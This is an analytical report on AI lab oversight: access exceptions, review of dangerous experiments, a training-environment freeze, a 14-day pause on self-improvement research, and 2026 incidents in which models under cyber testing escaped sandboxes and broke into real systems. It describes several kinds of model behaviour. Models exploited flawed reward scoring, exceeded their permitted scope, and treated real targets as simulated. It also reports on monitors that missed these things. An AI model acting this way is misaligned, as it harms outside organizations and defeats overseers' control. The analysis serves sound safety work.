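Reporting only the number of exceptions granted would not be enough, because an exception does more damage the longer it lasts. In a steady state, the number of open exceptions equals the number granted per week times their average length in weeks. A lab that grants five a week, each lasting eight weeks, will have 40 open at any time. It could halve that by granting half as many or by closing them in half the time, but people outside the lab would not see the benefit of closing them sooner if it reported only the number granted.

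The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes some figures on failures of other controls that Anthropic published in its August 2026 risk report. The 133 million conversations concern filters on what a model may say, not access to its weights, but their disclosure shows that a lab can publish an embarrassing count.

The same risk report described a failure of access control. A few contractors used a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights.

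A count of known bypasses would also omit those in unmonitored places. If monitoring covered 80% of activity and found eight bypasses, the best estimate of the total would be ten, assuming bypasses were equally common everywhere. But people who want to avoid a control may prefer the unmonitored 20%, so the true total could be much higher.

A more useful disclosure would include the number of requests for access, the share that approvers refused, and the number and age of open exceptions. It would also include how many planted requests the approvers caught and how often test software managed to get data out. Yearly totals would reveal little about any particular weakness, and a lab that still worried about helping attackers could give the figures to an outside auditor, who could publish whether they had improved.

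## Approval of dangerous experiments

A lab has to decide which dangerous-capability experiments to run and who may use a version of the model with reduced safeguards. These decisions are rarer than permission prompts and can matter much more, so interrupting researchers for them is easier to justify.

### The steps a researcher meets

Labs' published policies deal more with whole models than with single experiments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 companies promise some oversight of whether they follow their own policies, and eight set conditions for halting a model's development. The count of eight is out of date because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments only make sense if other companies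 match them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how to control access to models with reduced safeguards. It leaves out risk governance, including who inside a company makes the decision. The steps below combine these documents with what Anthropic asks of the outside organizations that test its unreleased models, so any single lab may not follow every step.

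| Step | What happens | When the researcher notices |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | She writes down what she wants to test, on which model, and what the model may do | Always |
| Risk review | Someone else judges whether the experiment is worth the danger | Always, because she has to wait |
| Vetted access | The lab checks her identity and purpose, then opens the model to her | At the first request; later checks could run unnoticed |
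| Logging | Software records the runs and looks for unusual activity | Normally never |
| Stopping rules | A monitor ends a run that goes beyond its permitted scope | Only when a run stops |

The proposal can still be useful after the review. Anthropic asks its testers to tell the automatic monitor what is in scope. If the monitor takes the scope from the proposal, a vague proposal may lead it to stop legitimate runs or miss dangerous ones, which gives the researcher a reason to write it carefully.

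A reviewer also needs something concrete to examine, such as whether the model can solve the task, an example from Anthropic's practices. Agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it and may go outside the permitted scope. A reviewer could ask the researcher for a working solution, which is harder to produce without thinking than an assurance that the test is safe.

The stopping rule works better if the monitor ends the run first and alerts a person afterward, as Anthropic's classifier does. Requiring approval to stop would add another prompt that a busy researcher might dismiss.

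Stopping an experiment can mean losing work, and people have to be willing to accept that. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had begun to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. If a lab decides in advance what would justify such a loss, it has less room to rationalize continuing when the time comes.

### Who may use a model with reduced safeguards

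The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples of researchers who might need a model that refuses fewer requests. A safety researcher may want to find out what the model can do, and a medical researcher may need to discuss dangerous pathogens while developing a vaccine. The developer would verify who they are and review what they intend to do. It could also watch for warning signs, such as access from an unexpected place, and require the researchers to follow security practices.

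The report adds that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate when users work with sensitive or classified information. That would weaken the invisible control for some of the most sensitive work, so the lab would have to rely more on the initial vetting.

Vetting that relies on paperwork can be easy to fool. In one case, which Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security*, a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria from an American supplier in 1995. The supplier required customers to run an established laboratory, so he faxed false information on a forged letterhead, and the supplier approved his account and shipped the order. The authorities recovered the vials unopened, but the supplier's staff had become suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay and described the experiments he was planning.

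Vetted people can also use the wrong model by accident. A researcher who finishes a cyber test may leave the unfiltered model selected when she returns to ordinary coding. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A hard stop suits this case because it blocks only a model the researcher didn't mean to use and, unlike a warning label, doesn't depend on her noticing it.

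### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

Labs make a similar approval decision when they choose what a model will train on. In *reinforcement learning*, a model practices tasks and receives a reward for success. An *environment* supplies the setting and scoring for each task, and a faulty one can reward the model for cheating.

To learn the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Approving a flawed environment can therefore have serious consequences, even though it looks like a routine engineering decision.

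By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system reviewed them, but a person had to rule on every flag, and a backlog of unfixed problems grew. In April the company froze all changes to production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process and had environment owners test and repair their work. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

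The freeze reversed the default, so a flagged environment stayed out of training until someone fixed it. The hospital alert that blocked a dangerous drug combination did the same, and some patients waited for drugs they needed. Delaying a training environment harms nobody directly, so a lab can justify making "no" the default more easily than a hospital can.

The weak point was the people who judged the flags. They dismissed some correct ones as false positives, and Anthropic did not publish how many. Doctors who override most drug alerts have the excuse that many are irrelevant, but that excuse may be weaker here. The invented detector in the browser example, with its 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, was right in under 2% of its warnings because dangers were so rare. If one environment in ten is faulty, the share becomes

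(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

Someone who dismissed all these flags would be wrong two times out of three. Anthropic's real system may be less accurate, since the company expects to work with environment owners to make it more precise.

Lack of time is another likely cause. If more flags arrive each week than reviewers can properly examine, the backlog grows. Reviewers can shorten it at once by dismissing a flag, while upholding one creates work for a colleague and delays a training run. More alerts can then lead to less examination, even if every alert is correct. A lab that sends alerts to busy researchers also has to give them time to investigate.

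Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This makes careless dismissals harder, but reviewers may respond by upholding flags they would previously have examined and rejected. The company could measure how often each error occurs by giving a sample of past flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first decided.

### The 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this pause an experiment.

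According to the passage that Reece (2026) quotes in *Today's AI safety posts*, the wait is meant to prevent a new model from starting immediately on its successor and to give people more time to study the model before it contributes to the next one.

For the first purpose, the wait works as a limit that rules out one use of the model for a fixed time, whether or not anyone is thinking about the danger. The second purpose depends on what people do with the two weeks. As announced, the wait ends on a set date rather than when a particular test is finished, so the time could pass without anyone learning much. A capabilities researcher will notice that she can't use the new model, and the wait may remind her why, but a reminder alone wouldn't stop her from using it.

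The limit is also mild. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, predicts that the same wait, if kept up throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

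Amodei himself recommends that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland also wants a longer wait but sees some value in practicing the technique.

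The wording leaves loopholes because someone has to judge both whether a model "advances the frontier" and what an experiment is for. A lab that improves its models in many small steps could argue that no single model advances the frontier. A study of why a new model fails at a task could count as safety research in the first week and help train the model's successor in the third. Blocking the new model for everyone would remove the need to judge an experiment's purpose, but it would also stop the safety work that the wait is supposed to make time for.

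### A safety check that did not work

Biology labs have had to approve dangerous experiments for much longer than AI labs, and their failures are better documented. In June 2014 a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treated anthrax samples to kill the bacteria and, after two scientists found no growth on test plates, moved the samples from a high-containment laboratory to less protected ones.

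The scientists had read the plates after half the recommended time, apparently because of a misunderstanding on the phone. One of them then meant to sterilize and discard the plates but had trouble opening the sterilizer's door, so the plates went back into the incubator for another week. When a scientist took them out, anthrax had grown on one. CDC (2014) acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the problem if the door had opened. The agency judged it extremely unlikely that the samples had exposed anyone to live anthrax.

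The check was a salient control, but it failed silently. Two people had carried it out by hand, and its result gave them the confidence to move the samples. Reading the plates at the recommended time might not have helped, because nobody knows when the growth appeared. The laboratory had borrowed the method from colleagues who worked with a different bacterium. Someone would have had to test the check on a sample known to be dangerous to find out whether it could detect live anthrax.

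CDC concluded that the main cause was the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. It also found that a harmless strain would have been appropriate for the experiment. A reviewer could have asked why the scientists needed the dangerous strain, and switching to a harmless one might have removed the risk. That question is hard to raise with a filter or a log. In an AI lab, a reviewer could ask whether a test needs the most capable model, or requires turning off every safeguard at once.

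### What the pathogen rules cost

Formal approval also imposes burdens. The United States keeps a list of pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat, called *select agents*. Morse explains that institutions must register to hold them and may give access only to people with a legitimate need, and that the government checks those people for risk. By the end of 2012, the rules covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

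Dias and colleagues (2010) at Carnegie Mellon University measured research output before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* gives their figures, which can be used to calculate the cost per paper.

| | Papers per million dollars, before | After | Cost per paper, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
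| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |

Output per dollar did not change for *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the researchers used for comparison. Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive* reports that all the scientists the researchers spoke to complained about the paperwork.

The rules probably explain only part of the increase. The total number of papers rose even as the number per dollar fell. If this was true for anthrax alone, its funding must have grown by a factor of more than 5.7 (17 ÷ 3). New laboratories are expensive to build and take years to publish, so funding growth that large would have lowered output per dollar even without new rules. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't separate the two causes unless its funding grew just as fast. A count of papers also doesn't measure the thefts or accidents that the rules prevented.

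### Reviews that seem unfair

Researchers who resent a review may also try to get around it. In *The IRB Paradox*, Keith-Spiegel and Koocher (2005) argued this about institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. They drew on studies of fairness in organizations, which suggest that people care about how an authority reaches its decision and how it treats them, as well as the decision itself. A researcher who thinks a board has treated her unjustly may feel entitled to deceive it, and the board will rarely find out. An overzealous board could therefore put some subjects at greater risk.

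The article argues for a likely mechanism but does not measure how often researchers deceive their boards. Its argument still adds to the idea of a compliance budget, which is mainly about effort. A quick refusal without a reason takes little of a researcher's time but may anger her more than a slow review by people who take her seriously. Reviewers in an AI lab could give reasons, apply the same standard to senior and junior staff, and let researchers appeal.

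### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

A pathogen goes on the select-agent list because scientists already know it is dangerous, but a lab often has to run a dangerous-capability experiment to find out whether a new AI model is. The reviewer therefore has to judge the experiment's risk before seeing the result that would reveal it, and can only extrapolate from earlier models.

The number of runs also differs. Anthropic notes that testers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times. A committee could not examine every run, so it has to approve a class of experiments and leave software to monitor the individual runs. Software can do this well because it can record everything a model does and end a run within moments. Much of the record-keeping that burdened the anthrax researchers could therefore happen in the background.

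AI experiments are in some ways harder to control than experiments on bacteria, which do not search for gaps in the procedure. A cyber test rewards a model for persisting and finding ways around obstacles. The incidents of 2026, in which models under test gained unauthorized access to real systems, began in approved evaluations, so approval at the start can't replace containment.

The select-agent rules are also law, with prison terms for some offenses. A laboratory under pressure can't rewrite them, but an AI company can revise its own policy, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Researchers may take an internal review less seriously if they have seen management change rules that became inconvenient.

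### Splitting and relabeling experiments

The strongest objection to formal review is that researchers will describe their work so as to avoid it. Suppose review is compulsory above a risk score of *T*, and an experiment scores *R*. If the parts' scores add up to *R*, dividing the experiment into more than *R*/*T* equal parts puts every part below the threshold. Each part may also look harmless to an honest reviewer, like the code that reads a single weight in RAND's example. A researcher gains from splitting an experiment whenever it takes her less time than the review would.

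Work can also escape review without anyone intending to evade it. After a similar accident in 2006, the CDC laboratory began requiring its lead scientist's signature before anyone transferred DNA from dangerous bacteria. The samples in 2014 were not DNA preparations, and the staff did not follow that procedure. National rules had a similar gap. Only laboratories that had shipped or received anthrax since 1997 had to register, so the list of laboratories holding anthrax that the FBI requested after the 2001 attacks was probably incomplete.

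A lab can close part of this gap by basing the trigger on what its own systems record, such as which model a researcher opens and which safeguards are off. A researcher who calls a cyber test a routine check would still activate the trigger when she opens the unfiltered model she needs for it. The lab could also add up the risk scores across a whole project, although the total can understate the danger of two results combined.

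With a trigger like that, a pause that researchers notice seems justified for two kinds of decision: the first use of a model with reduced safeguards, and any later widening of what the model may do. These decisions are rare enough that habituation should be slow, and a reviewer can change the experiment as well as refuse it. Coding-agent users approve nearly every command but reject many of the plans they see. Repeated runs within an approved scope need only monitoring. Reviewing those runs too would recreate the permission prompt and give researchers a good reason to split their work.

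No study seems to have compared AI labs with and without such a review, so its effect on evasion is unknown. A lab could estimate how much work escapes review by regularly giving reviewers a random sample of the experiments that skipped it, with the owners' labels removed, and asking which ones should have been reviewed. If the share that should have been reviewed rises after the lab makes the review slower or stricter, researchers are probably relabeling their work.

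## Sandboxes for testing models

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its cyber tests had run with the sandbox open, although no researcher had bypassed a control. It later traced the earliest incident to January.

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that testers use the sandbox to carry out the actions a model takes with its tools, such as running code it has written. The model itself runs outside the sandbox, so even a properly sealed sandbox needs one outside connection, to the model, and the danger is that some other connection also works.

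### An open connection that nobody noticed

The tests came from Irregular, a security company that builds and helps run cyber evaluations for several labs. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Staff at both companies believed this, but a misunderstanding had left the test machines connected. In a few runs, the model found real systems while looking for its fictional target and broke into them using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

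None of Anthropic's own controls alerted it to the incidents. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed an incident in its own testing, which prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar ones. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. They involved 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

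Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, again by chance. It was collecting transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models, when it came across a set that its first search had missed. In one transcript, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

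The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like.

### Why daily work did not reveal it

A researcher running these tests would see the prompt, the model's score and perhaps some of the transcript. The prompt included the words "no internet access" whether or not they were true. Almost every run stayed inside the simulation, so the score didn't show whether the sandbox was isolated either, and a researcher could follow every procedure for months without finding out.

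The effort a control takes doesn't determine how well it shows whether it is working. Typing "I confirm that the sandbox is sealed" takes effort but reveals nothing about the network. A status light takes no effort, and its value depends on what it is based on. A light based on the test plan would have stayed green throughout, because the plan called for no internet access. If the light had been based on a live attempt to connect to an outside address, it could have turned red on the first day.

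The fault was also much easier to find than the harm it caused. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs. If it had reviewed a random 5% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of including at least one of the six harmful ones. But the connection was presumably open in every run of a misconfigured environment, so testing it once in each environment would have been enough to find the fault.

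Live monitoring could also have helped. The runs in the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody was reading the transcripts during that time. The transcripts contained plenty of evidence that the targets were real. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 even wrote in its reasoning that the system was real.

However, monitoring for harmful behavior is difficult in a cyber test. Irregular points out that the logs are full of attacks the model is supposed to carry out, and that most existing classifiers flag these too. A network alarm avoids this problem in a test that needs no internet access, because any successful connection to an outside site is a fault, whatever the model is trying to do. False alarms should therefore be rare.

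Anthropic found other faults like the open connection at Irregular when it checked recent evaluations of unreleased models on its own systems. Models had made use of various sandbox misconfigurations, but none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox, which may be why nobody had dealt with them sooner.

### One evaluator, several labs

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organizations during tests with the evaluator Irregular. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on July 29, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain.

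When labs share an evaluator, silent failures are more damaging because one mistake can affect several labs at once. Sharing can also spread fixes faster, since a lab that tests its own connection may find a fault that affects its competitors.

Irregular describes working under time pressure, with a typical round of thousands of simulations due in about 48 to 72 hours. In one test, staff invented a name for the target company that turned out to match a real web domain. They normally check for this, but missed it because the domain was little known. Irregular adds that someone can register a matching domain after a test is designed, so evaluators should recheck their environments before each run.

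The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that rechecking only helps if the domain became a problem after the test was designed. Irregular does not say whether it did. The company also doesn't say how many incidents there were in total, give dates for its repairs, or say who is responsible for them. According to Woodward, "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." A lab that hires an evaluator on such assurances again relies on a statement it can't check.

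UK AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave models internet access for a test that began on July 25. It named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. Models from OpenAI and another lab took 19 actions that went too far. On July 28 the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

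The institute found its problem in three days, while the first incident in Irregular's environments went unnoticed for about six months. The difference fits the awareness claim, since people who know a connection is open have a reason to watch it. But the institute may instead have had better monitoring, and one case of each is too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Warning signs at OpenAI

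In the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw warning signs in late May, but the people leading the response to a related problem in early July did not understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

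This failure therefore did produce some signs. But a visible fault helps only if the person who sees it knows what it means and can reach someone with the authority to stop the work. A red light in front of a junior researcher with a deadline might have had no more effect than the signs in May.

### The repairs, sorted by salience

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Its fixes add several more layers. It asks every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, and says it follows them too. The table lists these practices along with Anthropic's changes to its own systems.

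| Repair | When a researcher notices it |
|---|---|
| Having the model try to escape, under close human supervision, before the evaluations start | Always |
| Stating in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed | When she writes the prompt |
| Verifying the isolation before every evaluation | Every time if she does it by hand; only when it fails if software does it |
| Automatic blocking of escape attempts, which also alerts a person | When it blocks something |
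| Controls that stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection | When she makes that mistake |
| Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests | Normally never |

The escape test causes the most friction. Evaluators have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants them to do this without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. With only 48 hours for a whole round, a 12-hour escape test would use a quarter of the time, and evaluators would be tempted to skip it. Anthropic suggests doing this testing at length before any evaluations begin, when the schedule is less tight.

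Stating the scope takes only a few sentences. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access." If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

But instructions can become less effective during a long run. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident involving its Mythos 5 model from points close to harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 55% when there was one step in between, and 40% when there were three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An instruction at the start of a run might work better, since the attack was already under way in these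 replays, but it still couldn't replace closing the connection.

Automatic blocking does not depend on the model's cooperation. In tests on the incident transcripts, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. The automatic command checks from its coding agent would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

A separate monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that everything around it was simulated. The monitor treated this as true, relying on a statement about the environment as the staff had. A lab can reduce this risk by giving at least one monitor only the network traffic, so that the model's writing can't influence it.

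The controls against accidentally using weaker protection would not have prevented these incidents, because Anthropic had removed the safeguards on purpose.

### Rules for outside evaluators

Both companies believed the sandbox was sealed, and it seems neither had tested it thoroughly. A similar failure can occur when two nurses check a drug and each relies on the other. A rule that "the isolation must be verified" could fail in the same way unless it names the person responsible.

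It is probably safest for the lab and the evaluator to each run their own test. The evaluator knows the network, but the lab's test would also catch a misunderstanding about what the evaluator agreed to provide. Both should test from inside the sandbox, where the model's commands run, because another machine may have different access.

Some tests need internet access. Irregular argues that removing it can make an evaluation unrealistic, since real attackers use the internet. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gives few details about how it has fixed the problems. When a test needs an exception, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

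An approved exception makes the connection test harder to interpret, because a successful connection no longer means the sandbox is broken. The test would have to try a list of permitted and forbidden destinations and compare the results with what the lab approved. The exception should also end when the evaluation that needed it ends. Otherwise, the next team could inherit network access without knowing it.

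OpenAI said in August that it would review its rules for outside testers, including how it agrees on a test's scope, handles requests for internet access and decides when a test must stop. It also planned clearer procedures for reporting incidents.

### Accepting slower research

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it was introducing strict infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it dealt with the vulnerabilities. In late August, it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research." It had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

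One of its new rules adds further interruptions. When monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This keeps a run from continuing just because a busy responder hasn't dealt with the alert. But if most alerts turn out to be false, responders will be under pressure to declare new ones false before the 30 minutes are up.

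OpenAI is also using its models to continuously simulate attacks that test how well its systems are isolated. Researchers need not notice these tests unless one succeeds.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which also paused some of its testing and training, has said how much research it lost. The time needed for simple connection tests is easier to estimate. If each test took one minute, running one before each of 1,000 evaluations would take about 17 hours of machine time. Even if the tests had only a modest chance of preventing a suspension, that is very little compared with the weeks of work they might save.

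### Prompts compared with a visible test

The workaround claim hardly applies to the open connection, because nobody was trying to avoid an interruption. But the case is a reason not to treat more prompts as the remedy. If a prompt had asked researchers to confirm that the sandbox was sealed, they would have said yes, believing that it was. Even a careful approver who read the test plan and the prompt would have found the same wrong information in both.

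The case supports the awareness claim more, but only its second part, that people fail to notice when an unseen control stops working. Researchers knew that the sandbox existed and that the test depended on it, but they had no way to see whether it was working. A routine, visible test of the connection could have shown them, and Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

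RAND proposed a continual test of this kind in 2024, before the accident, so the idea did not depend on hindsight. The test also requires few enough resources to be worth running without knowing that a fault exists.

A connection test can find a connection that someone left open, but not an unknown flaw that a capable model might exploit. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July incident. A lab would need to test several routes, because a test that tries one website will miss the others, and repeat the test during the run, because a test at the start of a 34-hour run will miss a change in the tenth hour.

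### How long the test would stay meaningful

Like other repeated checks, a connection test that a researcher runs by hand may become a ticked box after a hundred identical results.

A lasting fault gives people more than one chance, however. Suppose they notice an open connection only 13.6% of the time, the rate at which testers refused the planted commands in Anthropic's coding study. If each evaluation is an independent chance, it would take about seven evaluations on average for someone to notice (1 ÷ 0.136). The probability that nobody notices in *k* evaluations is

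(1 − 0.136)^*k*

which falls to about 5% after 20 evaluations. Even careless readers would thus probably find the fault long before six months had passed.

That estimate is too optimistic if the same person runs every test, because someone who has stopped reading the result will miss it each time. Rotating the job among several people would make their chances of noticing more independent, but it would not undo any harm done during the first few evaluations.

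Software can remove most of this problem by blocking an evaluation from starting unless the test shows that the sandbox is sealed. Researchers then notice the test only when something is wrong, and nobody has to read the result on an ordinary day. Researchers who urgently need to run an evaluation should have a quick way to get the network fixed, because some will switch the test off if that is the only quick way forward.

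An automatic test can fail silently. If it tries to contact a server that no longer exists, it will report "no connection" from any network, including an open one. The software should therefore run the same test from a machine that has internet access and continue only if that machine connects. The safety check in the anthrax incident lacked this kind of comparison.

Drills would test the whole arrangement, including the people who respond. With no model running, someone opens the connection on purpose and checks whether the software blocks the evaluation and whether the right person is notified. A lab that runs 250 evaluations a year and holds a drill before one in 25 will run ten drills a year. That is enough to reveal an arrangement that usually fails, but not to show that it almost never fails. Even if all ten drills succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, because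 an arrangement with that rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

When software does the testing, a person can still usefully check whether it covers every route, whether anyone has changed the network since the last review, and whether a new exception is necessary. The answers vary from one evaluation to the next, so these checks are less likely to become automatic than copying down the same result.

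### Outside reviews

Anthropic's account of the incidents has changed. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to a failure of the models' training. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward treating real systems as simulated, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It still thinks sealed sandboxes would have prevented the incidents.

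METR agreed to investigate independently. The agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. It was to run for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December.

METR published another report on October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this fairly brief review only on the company's internal risk report, so it can't settle whether the repaired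 sandboxes work.

METR also wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Investigators of sandbox incidents would also need records of the isolation tests that passed. If those records show only that each test passed, an investigator could ask the lab to open a connection and rerun the test.
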